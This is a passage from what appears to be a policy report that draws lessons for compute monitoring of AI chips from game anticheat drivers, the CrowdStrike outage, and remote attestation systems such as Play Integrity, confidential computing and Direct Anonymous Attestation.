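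Other cheat makers moved their code into the kernel. Riot Games' */dev/null* explained in February 2020 that an ordinary program has to query Windows to learn what is happening elsewhere in memory, and that a cheat in the kernel can change the result. Antivirus software has a similar problem, but the PC's owner wants it to work. A cheater, by contrast, will help the attack succeed, as the University of Birmingham's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market* points out.

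Anticheat companies have one big advantage over cheat makers, which is that they can get their drivers signed openly. Windows normally loads a driver into the kernel only if it carries an accepted digital signature, so a cheat maker has to abuse someone else's signed driver or certificate, or pose as a legitimate software firm.

### What the driver watches

*If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit* (Dorner and Klausner, 2024) examines four widely used anticheat systems: BattlEye, Easy Anti-Cheat, FACEIT and Riot's Vanguard. Between them, these systems scan the game's memory for known cheats, list the programs and drivers running on the PC, and look for anything tampering with the game. They also collect serial numbers from parts such as disks and network cards, so that a banned player can't just open a new account on the same machine. All four send some of this information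 to the companies behind them.

BattlEye and Easy Anti-Cheat load their drivers when the player starts a game. FACEIT and Vanguard load theirs when Windows starts, even if the owner doesn't plan to play, because a cheat that enters the kernel first can hide from everything that loads later. Since Vanguard's driver is already running before the game starts, it can check for tampering during that time. It also blocks drivers with known flaws from loading after it.

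The driver is only one part of Vanguard. *A message about Vanguard from our security privacy teams* (Hymes, Hillick and colleagues, 2020) explains that an ordinary program, the client, detects cheats during a game, using instructions from Riot's servers. The client uses the driver to check that nobody has tampered with Windows or with the client itself. If the client can't find the driver, it treats the PC as untrusted, and the player can't play *Valorant*.

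### The Vanguard dispute

Riot introduced Vanguard with *Valorant* in 2020, and players immediately objected to its always-on kernel driver, partly on security grounds. Saleem Rashid, an independent researcher quoted by TechSpot, warned that drivers have fewer protections against attack than normal programs and that "a bug will crash the entire OS, not just the game."

Riot replied that three outside security firms had audited Vanguard, and that one had attacked it without inside knowledge and failed to get in. Hymes and colleagues said the driver collects nothing and sends nothing back to Riot, and they announced higher rewards for reporting flaws in Vanguard. TechPowerUp's *Valorant Anti-Cheat Software Can Now Be Turned Off* reported that Riot also added an off switch. According to Dot Esports, a player can close Vanguard from a taskbar icon but has to restart the PC before playing again.

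Vanguard's users are much better off than Sony BMG's customers were, because they can see that it is running and can stop or uninstall it, losing only access to the game. But at launch Vanguard also caused trouble for players who weren't cheating, by blocking some flawed drivers that their hardware needed, including one that controlled keyboard lighting. Cheaters had been using that driver to get into the kernel, so Riot kept blocking it until the driver's developers released a new version.

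Players also worried about Riot's owner, the Chinese company Tencent. Koskinas told Push to Talk that Tencent had no access to Vanguard and used a different anticheat system in China. He later wrote that anticheat data had never left Riot's "warehouse". Researchers can watch what a PC sends over the network, but they can't see what happens to the data after it reaches Riot, so players have to take his word for it. Operators who run Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence likewise can't see what happens to their data after it reaches Nvidia.

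Riot extended Vanguard to *League of Legends* in April 2024, starting in the Philippines, and planned to cover every region except China by the end of the month, according to Riot Games' *What is Vanguard?*. Koskinas said that in recent months as many as 1 in 15 *League* games worldwide had included a bot or a player using a script to automate play, rising to 1 in 5 in some regions. Some players then complained that Vanguard had broken their PCs or taken screenshots of their desktops. Riot had not confirmed any cases of broken hardware, according to Gameland's *Is Vanguard really bricking LoL players' PCs?*. But Koskinas acknowledged that while turning on a security chip that Vanguard required, a few players had changed another setting that could stop Windows from starting.

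In June 2026, six years after the original complaints, Riot stopped loading the driver at start-up on PCs that pass a list of security checks, a change announced in Riot Games' *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space*. The change depends on a new Windows feature that records every driver loaded since start-up, according to TweakTown's *Vanguard no longer has to run at startup*. Riot can read this record when a game begins, so its driver no longer has to load at start-up.

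About 34% of players' machines qualified for Vanguard's on-demand mode at first, and Koskinas expected the share to rise by one or two percentage points a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Riot Vanguard adds an on-demand mode that stops anti-cheat loading at boot* (2026). At that rate, it would now be 40–45%. Most other players can qualify by changing their settings, but about 3% would need new hardware, according to Full Cleared's *Riot's Vanguard no longer has to run at all times*.

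A compute monitor could take the same approach. If the server's maker provided a trustworthy record of what had run, a regulator could ask to see it, and operators wouldn't have to keep another company's code in their kernels. They would still have to trust the recorder's builder, which in Riot's case is Microsoft.

Vanguard's purpose has also grown. In September 2026 Riot used the Vanguard name for a system that detects skilled players who log in to other people's accounts to raise their rank. Out of Games' *Riot's Vanguard Anti-Boost Hits VALORANT as 296K Accounts Punished for Rank Manipulation* reports 296,416 punished accounts across the two games. Riot had said in 2024 that it would use Vanguard for this, and many players probably welcome it. But a player who accepted a kernel driver in 2020 to keep out aimbots now has a system that also checks who is at the keyboard. A rule for compute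 monitoring should fix the monitor's purposes in advance, or require new approval to add one.

### Does kernel access reveal more?

Riot's best argument is that the driver makes little difference to privacy. "We can already see everything we need to from user-mode," Koskinas wrote, meaning from an ordinary program. Paul Chamberlain, who led anticheat at Riot and later on *Fortnite*, told Push to Talk that an ordinary program could record someone's webcam or steal their passwords and bank details.

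On a typical home PC this is mostly right. A program that a player starts can usually open any file the player can, so trusting Riot's game but not its driver does little to protect the player's photos and documents. The argument is also consistent with Riot's need for a driver, because an ordinary program can collect plenty of data but can't verify that a cheat hasn't altered it first.

Koskinas says Vanguard collects fairly little data. Many of its checks send back only a yes or no. Riot also logs the location of every code library loaded into *League*, a location that can include the user's name, and keeps this kind of data in readily accessible storage for 14 days. He won't publish a full list of what Vanguard examines because cheaters would use it.

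The argument has limits even for game anticheat. Windows protects some of its own programs from ordinary software, and kernel code can get past that protection. Dorner and Klausner found that BattlEye's driver monitors calls to and from the part of Windows that checks login passwords. BattlEye does this because attackers have abused that component, but the monitoring shows that kernel code can reach more than an ordinary program can. Chamberlain's reply also concerns what a dishonest publisher could do, so it doesn't answer Rashid's worry about what an intruder could do with a flaw in an honest publisher's driver.

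On a rented AI server, the argument mostly fails. Customers' work runs inside virtual machines. An ordinary program on the host normally can't read them, but code in the host's kernel often can, unless the customer uses confidential computing. Moving a monitor from an ordinary program into the kernel could therefore give it access to model weights and customers' data.

### How well it works

Riot's own figures show a large drop in cheating in *League of Legends*. In a follow-up about three months after the anticheat's launch, mirageofpenguins reported more than 175,000 bans for cheating. Bot play had fallen from over a million hours a day to under 5,000, and cheaters were banned after fewer than 10 games, down from more than 45. Only 1 ranked game in 200 still included someone using a script.

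That last figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 1 in 15, which also counted bots and wasn't limited to ranked games. Riot can also count only the cheats it eventually detects, so a cheat that evaded Vanguard completely would make the figures look better. The fall in bot hours is easier to believe, because Riot can recognise bots by their bad play and very low picture quality without detecting the software.

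Koskinas put false bans at under 1 in 10,000, which would be at most 17 of the 175,000. He counted only bans that were for something other than cheating in *League* and that Riot had reversed. He put players whose accounts had been stolen, or who had bought a banned person's old hardware, in separate categories. *Valorant player claims to have inherited hardware ban through secondhand CPU* (Litchfield, 2026) reports a recent hardware complaint, though Riot disputed parts of the story. AI chips are also resold, so a blacklist of serial numbers would need a quick way for an innocent buyer to clear a chip.

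Electronic Arts recently replaced Easy Anti-Cheat in *Apex Legends* with Javelin, its own kernel anticheat system (Kicevski, 2026, *Apex Legends Will Move PC Anti-Cheat to EA Javelin Anticheat*). GamesRadar+ reported in *As Battlefield 6 cheats already infest the open beta* that Javelin blocked more than 330,000 players during the game's public test, but that cheaters were present from the first day. The number of blocked players doesn't show how many cheaters got through.

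EA also publishes a "match infection rate", its estimate of the share of matches with a cheater in them. *Battlefield 6's July Anti-Cheat Rate* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that the rate was 4.76% at the end of July 2026, down from a peak of 5.74%. That is almost ten times Riot's 1 in 200, or 0.5%, partly because a big *Battlefield* match has 64 players and a *League* match has 10. If cheaters were spread evenly, the figures would mean about 1 cheater per 1,300 players in *Battlefield* and 1 per 2,000 in *League*. Regulators who asked data-centre firms for a violation rate would need to settle what to count before comparing firms.

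The best independent evidence comes from the market for cheats. In *Anti-Cheat*, Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied 80 websites that sell cheats and estimated that these sites took in between $12.8 million and $73.2 million a year. They also ran 14 tests of anticheat defences on 11 shooting games, ranked the games by the results, and compared the ranking with the price of cheats. For 37 days, they used the sellers' status pages to track how often each cheat was working.

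| Game | Where its anticheat runs | Rank for strength | Average time cheats were working |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Valorant* | Kernel, from start-up | 1 | 50% |
| *Fortnite* | Kernel | 2 | 70% |
| *Overwatch 2* | Ordinary program | 6 | 74% |
| *Call of Duty: Warzone* | Kernel | 8 | 72% |
| *Counter-Strike 2* | Ordinary program | Joint 9 | 86% |
| *Battlefield 1* | Mostly on the publisher's servers | 11 | 98% |

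Games with stronger defences had more expensive cheats (a correlation of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and cheats that worked less of the time (−0.77). A game's popularity was almost unrelated to the price of its cheats. With only 11 games, these correlations could be partly due to chance, and the tests didn't cover detection on publishers' servers. But cheat prices are harder to manipulate than a publisher's count of bans. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (2025) likewise concludes that strong kernel defences make cheating costlier and less convenient without ending it. Collins and colleagues found cheats on sale for every game they studied.

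Kernel access didn't guarantee a strong defence either. *Warzone*'s driver detected none of the researchers' kernel-level tests. *Overwatch 2*, which ran as an ordinary program, ranked above two games with kernel drivers, partly because it banned people for lighter offences and required a new phone number for each new account. A regulator might similarly get more from tougher penalties and better identity checks than from more privileged software.

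Some cheating has also moved outside the PC. Koskinas listed separate devices that read the PC's memory, faked mouse movements, and software that recognises targets from the picture on the screen. *Vanguard反作弊系統深入核心 PC遊戲架構迎來鎖定時代* (何, 2026) describes the same shift to image recognition and external hardware. Riot says it can detect some of these devices, and Koskinas thinks cheats that only read the screen aren't very good. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to run the forbidden job on unmonitored servers, and no amount of privilege on the declared servers would reveal it.

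### When the monitor is the danger

An anticheat company can lose control of its own software. In 2013 an employee of ESEA, an American gaming league, used its anticheat program to mine bitcoin on players' PCs. New Jersey's attorney general said the code had reached about 14,000 computers and earned roughly $3,500 in two weeks. ESEA agreed to a $1 million settlement, but had to pay only $325,000 if it complied with the terms. The mining code arrived in an update after launch, so an outside audit before launch would not have stopped it. A monitor on AI servers would need more than one person to approve each release, because an insider could use it to steal far more valuable computing time.

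An anticheat driver can also endanger people who never installed the game. In 2022 the security company Trend Micro reported that criminals had used the driver from *Genshin Impact* to shut down antivirus software before a ransomware attack. The attackers brought the driver with them, and Windows accepted it because its signature was valid. Researchers had publicly described the driver's flaw two years earlier. Clint Sereday, the head of anticheat at Roblox, told Push to Talk that cheat makers also used an anticheat driver from *Street Fighter V* for years, even against other games.

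Fixing the latest version doesn't solve this problem, since attackers can keep a copy of the old one. Whoever signs a compute monitor needs a way to make machines reject flawed versions. That may be disruptive, because withdrawing a signature can also stop lawful software from working.

Dorner and Klausner scored the four anticheat systems on seven traits of rootkits, such as hiding from other software, loading when the computer starts and being hard to remove. They called any system that scored four or more rootkit-like. FACEIT scored five, Vanguard four, BattlEye three and Easy Anti-Cheat two. For comparison, they also scored Flame, malware discovered in the Middle East in 2012, which got five.

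The scores are useful for identifying concerns but measure danger only roughly. Every trait counts equally, and the scale doesn't account for whether users knew what they were installing. The researchers also relied on other people's analyses, including some by cheat developers. All four systems got points for disguising their code and for sending information back. Vanguard got one of its points for loading at start-up, so on a PC that uses the 2026 on-demand mode, its score would presumably drop to three and it would no longer count as rootkit-like.

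Anticheat software can also weaken a PC's other defences. Dorner and Klausner found that FACEIT told players to turn off memory integrity, a Windows feature that protects the kernel. Riot's on-demand mode requires players to turn it on. A rule for AI servers should require Riot's approach and reject any monitor that needs the operator to disable existing protection.

Anticheat also has to keep working as Windows changes. In June 2025 Microsoft issued an emergency update because PCs might restart unexpectedly when players opened games that used Easy Anti-Cheat (Microsoft, *June 11, 2025—KB5063060 (OS Build 26100.4351) Out-of-band*, 2025).

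### The CrowdStrike outage

The most expensive failure of a kernel monitor involved security software rather than game anticheat. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its software for detecting intruders on business computers. The update was a small data file that specified what Falcon's driver should look for, and it left the driver itself unchanged. The driver mishandled the file and crashed Windows, and many computers crashed again each time they restarted.

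Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's file affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had $5.4 billion in direct losses.

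CrowdStrike had sent the file to all its customers at once, and even those who had chosen to delay new software versions could not delay files of this kind. The company later promised to release such updates in stages and give customers more control over them. Microsoft met security companies that September to discuss safer designs, and in June 2025 it announced a preview of a Windows platform that would let antivirus and similar tools run outside the kernel. Tools that get reliable information from Windows have less need to run in the kernel to collect it.

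Koskinas responded to the outage in his 2024 follow-up, without naming CrowdStrike. He explained that Vanguard's driver loads no new instructions at start-up. The client sends them only during a game, and they disappear at the next restart. If the driver fails to finish loading, it won't try again until the player updates or reinstalls it, so the PC should still start.

These are sensible precautions for a compute monitor, but the last one is harder to copy. When Vanguard fails, a player can't play for an evening. When a monitor on AI servers fails, the rule must either allow the servers to run unmonitored or require them to stop. Allowing them to run gives a dishonest operator a reason to make the monitor fail, but stopping them could be very expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, stopping 10,000 chips for three days would cost about $1.4 million in lost rental, not counting the harm to customers.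 A reasonable compromise would be a short grace period during which the operator can keep working but has to admit an inspector.

### Players shut out

The best-known group that Riot shut out as a side effect was people who played *League* on Linux. Riot had never officially supported them, but they had found a way to run the Windows version. On the day before his 2024 post, Koskinas counted just over 800 of them. A Riot employee had given a similar figure, about 700, in 2020, according to League of Linux. 何 reports that Vanguard also shut out people using Valve's Steam Deck, a handheld games computer that runs Linux.

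Koskinas gave two main reasons. Linux didn't give Riot a good enough way to confirm how a PC had started or what was in its kernel, and the many versions of Linux differ in frustrating ways. Supporting it would also have given cheat makers a weaker system to move to. With so few players affected, Riot decided the risk wasn't worth it. This seems a defensible decision for a game, though players who had done nothing wrong got no alternative.

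Riot exempted Macs because fewer cheating tools existed for them. Some bot operators then tried to return using old Mac software. Koskinas expected similar evasion if Riot used Vanguard in only some countries, and joked that cheaters would move from Vietnam to the Philippines and then to Singapore. Export officials face a similar problem when they single out countries for tighter checks.

Players with a supported operating system may still have the wrong settings. On Windows 11, *League* requires Secure Boot, which lets a PC start only with approved software, and a TPM 2.0, a security chip that stores keys. Koskinas wrote that Riot valued the chip mainly as a hardware identity that is very hard to replace, so a banned player can't easily come back. FACEIT bans people for running its software in a virtual machine and makes players disable a Windows feature that many programmers use.

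Riot seems to have learned to use these requirements more selectively. It plans to keep its newest checks optional except for the most competitive players and the most unusual devices, according to PC Gamer's *You can finally turn Riot's Vanguard anti-cheat off*. A compute rule could similarly require the most intrusive checks only of the largest clusters, sparing university laboratories.

### What changes on an AI server

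The biggest technical difference is that most AI servers run Linux. Collins and colleagues assume that a cheater uses an unaltered copy of Windows, because cheat sellers can't expect customers to install a modified operating system. Microsoft's signature rules therefore put most cheats at a disadvantage. But a data-centre owner can compile its own Linux kernel and decide what goes in it, so a monitor in that kernel would be no better placed to catch the owner than an ordinary anticheat program is to catch a cheat in the Windows kernel.

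A publisher also runs the servers that players want to reach. If Vanguard isn't working, Riot refuses the connection and the cheater can't play. But an AI developer can train a model on its own machines without connecting to the chipmaker or the regulator. The chipmaker could withhold repairs, updates and future sales, but these penalties take effect slowly and matter less to a smuggler who never expected support.

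Riot's anticheat has to work on millions of PCs, some with odd keyboards and old drivers, while a data centre may have thousands of nearly identical servers. This makes some parts of monitoring easier, because the data centre's engineers can test a new monitor on a few servers and agree on a short list of approved software. Such a list could cause fewer false alarms than Riot's checks do, although it would have to allow virtual machines, which cloud companies use every day but anticheat systems treat as suspicious.

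But those trying to evade compute monitoring would be much richer than game cheaters. Cheats in the Birmingham study cost between $10 and $240 a month, so a defence that doubled the price might deter a teenager. Smugglers on the scale of the alleged $2.5 billion Super Micro scheme could afford to hire a team of specialists to defeat one monitor, and a state could keep the method secret for years. Riot learns about many cheats because sellers have to advertise them. A regulator would have no such market to watch, and might take a long period without reported bypasses as a sign that its monitor was working.

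## Remote attestation in use and the people it shuts out

Riot could stop loading its driver at start-up because Windows now records which drivers a PC has run. Remote attestation gives a distant party a signed report of this kind, so that party doesn't need its own monitor in the kernel. Banks use it to check customers' phones, and cloud customers use it to check the servers they rent. People were already arguing in 2003 about whether a computer should report on its owner.

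### The dispute over trusted computing

In the early 2000s, Microsoft and a consortium of hardware makers, the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), planned to build new security hardware into PCs. The TPM chip that *League of Legends* now requires came out of this work. In *Trusted Computing*, a paper for the digital rights group EFF, Schoen (2003) saw real benefits in three of the four planned features, which would keep programs out of one another's memory, protect what the user types and sees, and lock files to the program that made them. Schoen objected mainly to the fourth, remote attestation.

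An attestation report can help a computer's owner by revealing that a virus has altered the operating system, but the report changes in the same way when the owner alters the system on purpose. In 2003, some banks claimed to require Microsoft's browser, but customers could get around this by setting another browser to identify itself as Microsoft's. Schoen expected attestation to prevent this, and to let companies shut out competitors' software for reasons unrelated to security. A bank could refuse to serve owners who declined to send a report.

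Schoen proposed "owner override", which would let someone sitting at the computer with the owner's credentials make it sign a report describing whatever software they chose. A virus couldn't do this, so a bank could still detect changes the owner didn't know about. An employer would also keep control of its staff's computers, because it owns them.

An unsigned blog post, Unlimited Freedom's *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003), replied a few days later that the override made attestation useless. It compared the idea to fixing the limitations of cryptographic certificates by letting anyone forge them, and said it would make more sense to ask for attestation to be dropped altogether. The post also argued that attestation could lead companies to offer new online services that they would otherwise consider too risky.

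The reply is right about any verifier that distrusts the owner. Schoen had conceded that owner override would rule out using attestation to stop cheating in online games, and would disappoint developers who wanted "to trust remote computers even while distrusting their owners". A government monitoring a data centre wants the same thing, so it can't let the owner rewrite the report, however fair the override might be to a home user. A cloud provider checking its tenants could accept owner override because the provider owns the machines.

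Better design won't remove this conflict, because a report either binds the owner or it doesn't. But a regulator can choose which owners to bind, how much of their software the report covers, and who decides which software passes.

### Google's certificate and GrapheneOS

The blogger also predicted that attestation would arrive slowly, because it needed a worldwide system for issuing and revoking keys. Google was in a good position to build one for Android. Its first version, SafetyNet, ran checks on the phone, and Google's servers signed the result for the app's server to verify, as *Detecting Misuse of Security APIs* (2023) describes. Google announced a replacement, Play Integrity, in 2022 and shut SafetyNet down completely in January 2025, according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026).

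Play Integrity can give three verdicts on a phone. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* sets out the requirements, which Google tightened in May 2025.

| Verdict | What a phone with Android 13 or later has to show | Can GrapheneOS get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | It is a physical Android device with a hardware attestation key | Yes |
| Device | Its bootloader is locked and it runs a manufacturer's certified system | No |
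| Strong | The same, plus security updates within the past year | No |

GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused operating system built on Android's open-source code, fails the two higher checks because Google hasn't certified it. To be certified, a system must pass hundreds of Google's compatibility tests, follow Android's security rules and ship with Google's anti-malware software.

The developers of GrapheneOS say that it is much more secure than the systems Google approves. Whether or not that is true, Google's verdicts are a poor measure of security. Keverenge (2026), in *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives*, points out that a phone with Android 12 or older can get the strong verdict without recent security patches. On newer phones, the device verdict doesn't require recent patches either. So a phone with years of unpatched flaws can pass while an up-to-date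 GrapheneOS phone fails.

GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* proposes that apps use Android's own hardware attestation instead. The phone's hardware signs a report that includes a fingerprint of the key used to verify the operating system. A bank could accept the fingerprints of manufacturers' systems and add those that GrapheneOS publishes, which cover 21 Pixel models. No single company would then decide which operating systems are acceptable for everyone, but each bank would have to maintain its own list, and someone who had compiled a private version of Android would still fail the check.

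A compute rule could likewise let the regulator approve software from several sources, including a university that compiles its own kernel, as long as someone competent had reviewed the software.

Google replies that Play Integrity doesn't block anyone, because developers decide what to do with the verdicts. It suggests milder responses than a ban, such as asking users of less trusted phones for more proof of identity. This is true, but developers have to opt in to see the basic verdict. By default, they learn only whether the phone is certified, so they can't distinguish GrapheneOS from a much more suspicious system. With a compute monitor, a chipmaker could likewise say that it only supplied verdicts, and the regulator could say that it only relied on them. An operator who received a wrong verdict would need a right of appeal against one of them.

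The May 2025 changes also had a privacy benefit. Google expected to collect about 90% fewer signals from each phone for its default verdict, because hardware evidence replaced many smaller clues. But it estimated that its new patch requirement would cut strong verdicts on newer phones by about 14.5%, even though the phones themselves hadn't changed. Similarly, an operator could lose its approved status overnight because a chipmaker had revised a definition.

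### Banks and public services

Banks can now enforce their choice of phone software, which the banks in Schoen's example could not really do with browsers. In August 2026, GrapheneOS complained that some of its users could no longer log in to Revolut, a financial app, although Revolut still supported Android 9, released in 2018 (Horne, 2026, *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut*). Volkswagen's app also stopped letting some GrapheneOS users control their cars.

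A Dutch case shows how a bank may come to make this choice. Since mid-October 2026, ASN Bank customers with uncertified systems have reported that the bank's app opens normally but often blocks payments through Wero, according to *Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026). Wero is due to replace iDEAL, a common way to pay in Dutch online shops, by the end of 2027. The Chinese version of the article, *荷蘭 ASN Bank 的 Wero 付款與 Play Integrity 檢查* (2026), describes letters that customers say they received from the bank and from Wero's operator, the European Payments Initiative (EPI).

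EPI reportedly wrote that hardware attestation could show where a phone had made a key, but not whether the app and operating system were intact. That seems mistaken, because Google describes hardware attestation as a strong signal that a phone has started with intact software, and GrapheneOS explains that the signed certificate also identifies the app. EPI's better argument is convenience, because Play Integrity combines evidence about the phone, the system and the app in one signed result. Users also report that two other banks' apps, from Triodos and N26, can make Wero payments on GrapheneOS. If so, Wero can work without excluding GrapheneOS users.

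These cases also weaken the 2003 argument that attestation makes new services possible. Google Wallet's contactless payments don't work on GrapheneOS phones, but Keverenge lists rival services that do, such as Curve Pay in Britain and much of Europe. North Americans, who make up about 35% of GrapheneOS users by the project's own count, have fewer alternatives.

Citizens who dislike the rules of their government's identity app can't switch to another government's, the way bank customers can often change banks. Waag, a Dutch research institute, reports that the Netherlands and Italy use Play Integrity in their digital identity wallets, which people will use to log in to public services and prove their age. Switzerland dropped Play Integrity over concerns about data protection, digital sovereignty and freedom of choice, and relies on Android's hardware attestation instead.

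Waag blames the EU's technical framework for recommending Google's service, and says Italy treated the recommendation as an obligation. But a European Commission official wrote in a letter of 12 August 2026, *EU Digital Wallet and Digital Sovereignty feedback*, that the rules "neither designate any commercial integrity service" nor recommend a particular platform's check. Each country must make sure that its wallet app is genuine, but can choose how. The Commission also publishes a demonstration wallet that countries need not copy.

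The letter is good evidence of what the rules require, but not of what developers will do with them. If a government leaves the method open, most firms may choose whatever the dominant supplier offers for free. Europa Press' *El proyecto de verificación de edad de la UE exige certificación* (2026) reports similar complaints about the EU's age-verification project. The Chip Security Act would also let the Commerce Department accept several kinds of mechanism, but if only Nvidia's were ready in time, an operator who objected to it would have little choice.

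### Attestation on the web

In 2023 Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity (WEI), which would have let a website ask for a signed statement about the device and software visiting it. They wanted websites to be able to recognise bots and fraud, as apps already could. Opponents thought this would make Schoen's web example come true. A site could have turned away browsers it didn't recognise, and EFF argues it could also have refused to serve people until they turned off their ad blockers.

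The engineers knew of this risk and considered withholding the statement from a random share of visits, so that a site that shut out everyone without one would lose many ordinary visitors. This precaution is sensible for websites, which only need to estimate how much of their traffic is fake. A chip regulator couldn't use it, because smugglers could pass off their missing replies as random gaps.

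In November 2023, after strong public opposition, Google (2023) announced that it was no longer considering WEI. It planned a narrower test for media players embedded in Android apps and said it had no plans to extend this to the wider web.

Attestation has since reached websites another way, through reCAPTCHA, Google's widely used test for telling people from bots. It can now ask visitors to scan a code with their phone. On Android, the scan requires a recent version of Google Play Services, so phones without Google's software fail by default, according to Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026). Desktop users may also need an approved phone to pass the check.

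EFF considers this as bad as WEI. That looks exaggerated for now, because Google describes the phone check as experimental and offers picture and sound tests to people who can't complete it. But these tests will become less useful as AI systems get better at solving them, and websites may eventually stop offering them. In June 2026, *Firefox for Android adding Google Integrity checks* (Sneddon, 2026) reported that even Mozilla, which had opposed WEI three years earlier, was adding Play Integrity support to its Android browser.

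### When the user checks the operator

In a data centre, the party that requests the attestation report is often the weaker one. With confidential computing, a hospital that wants to analyse patient records on a rented GPU can get reports from the server's processor and the GPU before it sends anything. If the reports match the software it expects, the hospital releases the key that decrypts the records inside the protected area. The cloud company's administrators never get that key.

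*When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) names the malicious infrastructure operator as the main adversary this technology is meant to defeat. Intel says its server version, TDX, lets customers use a cloud without having to trust its operators. Nvidia brought this kind of protection to GPUs with the H100 in 2023, and by May 2025 Google had announced cloud servers that combined TDX with Nvidia's GPU protection, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk.

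Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, gives iPhone users a similar check on Apple. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for the phone. Apple publishes a fingerprint of each version of the server software in a public log that it can add to but can't secretly rewrite. The iPhone sends requests only to servers running a logged version, and encrypts them so that no other server can read them. Apple also releases the software for researchers to examine and offers up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws.

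Apple still makes the server chips, certifies their keys and writes the iPhone software that does the checking, so users have to trust Apple a great deal. But a dishonest employee would find it much harder to read people's requests unnoticed. If Apple itself published server software that spied on users, the log would contain evidence that researchers could find.

These systems use much the same cryptography as Play Integrity, but they let customers check the provider's computers instead of letting the provider check theirs. A hospital that doesn't like a server's report can easily take its data elsewhere, but when a bank rejects a phone, the customer loses the service. Schoen made a similar distinction in 2003, arguing that attestation helps owners only if whoever receives the report shares their interests.

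A compulsory chip monitor would put the data-centre owner in the position of the bank's customer, but the government could still adopt a public log like Apple's. If every approved version of the monitoring firmware had to appear in the log, the owner could check that it was running the same code as everyone else, and not a special version that collected more. Outside researchers could examine the code as well, and the government's own check on the owner would be no weaker.

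### Proving that a device is genuine without naming it

A signing key that is unique to one device can also be used to track that device. If a phone used the same key with a bank, an employer and a clinic, the three could use it to match their records. The TCG's first solution was a trusted company that would identify each device and issue it temporary keys. The blog Unlimited Freedom called this "obviously never going to work".

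In 2004 researchers published Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), which the TCG added to its standard for TPMs. DAA builds on group signatures, in which each member has a secret key but outsiders check all the members' signatures with one public key. A verifier learns that some genuine device signed the report, but not which one. Ordinary group signatures also have a trusted official who can identify the signer if there is a dispute, but DAA does not.

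A verifier may still need to recognise a device that it has met before, for instance to stop one device from posing as a thousand. DAA allows this with a pseudonym. Suppose the device's secret is f and the verifier's name is b. The device computes:

N = H(b)^f

Here H turns the verifier's name into a number the calculation can use. The device proves that it has a certified secret f and used it to make N, without revealing f. The device produces the same N each time it deals with the same verifier but a different N for another verifier, and the two verifiers can't tell that both values came from the same device. *Preventing Attacks on Anonymous Data Collection* (2018) chose DAA for a system that had to limit how many records each anonymous user could send, partly because experts had reviewed DAA extensively.

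Anonymity makes it harder to exclude a device whose key has leaked. If the leaked key is public, a verifier can compute the pseudonym that key would produce and reject any report carrying that pseudonym. It has to repeat this for each leaked key, so a list of 10,000 keys requires up to 10,000 calculations per report. If a thief uses a key without publishing it, nobody can add it to the list. A verifier can ban a pseudonym linked to suspicious activity, but the same device will have a different pseudonym with other verifiers.

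*Data Minimisation in Communication Protocols* (2012) found similar drawbacks in anonymous identity systems. Short-lived credentials make revocation easier, but a bad one keeps working until it expires. Holding an abuser to account also requires a third party that everyone trusts to reveal the identity behind a transaction. Researchers are still working on better compromises, such as *Lara* (2025), a scheme for revoking access without linking what a user did before and after. Designers of the EU wallets have the same problem. *The two EU Wallet Unit Attestations* (Verheul, 2026) lists several goals for one wallet attestation, including providing a way to revoke the app and preventing the attestation from becoming a "super-cookie" that tracks people everywhere.

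Anonymous attestation of AI chips would suit some rules better than others. Suppose a treaty body uses a new name b each month and asks 50,000 declared chips to reply. Each genuine chip produces one pseudonym for that month, so the body can count the chips without learning which company each reply came from. If it receives 49,000 pseudonyms, it knows that 1,000 chips didn't reply.

But it doesn't know which 1,000, so an inspector can't ask to see them by serial number. Export officials need to trace individual chips, so anonymous attestation would withhold the information they most want. It could suit a treaty partner that only needed a total, although the network addresses of the replies would also have to be hidden.

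### When the root of trust fails

Attackers have extracted attestation keys from phones, and anyone with such a key can sign false reports until Google revokes it. For years, Android's rules made manufacturers put the same attestation key in at least 100,000 phones so that the key couldn't identify any one of them. But revoking a leaked key also made the other phones that shared it fail the check. Newer phones avoid this by fetching their own short-lived keys from Google.

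GrapheneOS recommends an additional defence called pinning, in which a service stores a particular phone's key and checks for the same key next time. A key stolen from another phone then can't be used to impersonate the pinned phone. A chip regulator could record each chip's key when an inspector first sees the chip, but this would remove any anonymity.

Server hardware has a more basic weakness. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue published TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server defeat the latest protections from Intel and AMD, as well as the GPU attestation that Nvidia builds on them. Intel (2025) said its protections do not cover this type of attack, and SecurityWeek reports that AMD took the same position.

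Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objected that physical access was exactly the threat these systems were supposed to protect against. Intel had promised that TDX would help protect data from "many hardware-based attacks", which a customer could easily take to mean more than Intel now accepts. But chipmakers also had a commercial reason for not covering physical attacks. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the trend has been towards protected environments that barely slow the computer down, even if they give up resistance to physical attacks.

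*C8s* (2026), a design for confidential cloud computing, is unusually explicit about what this means. The same company usually runs the cloud software and houses the machines. Users of the design don't have to trust that company's administrators, but they do have to trust the company not to interfere physically with the hardware.

A hospital can often reasonably trust a large cloud company not to attack its server, since the company would gain little and would lose customers after a scandal. A regulator that suspects the chip's owner can't rely on the same trust. The chipmaker can truthfully say that its product works as designed, because it wasn't designed to catch a dishonest owner.

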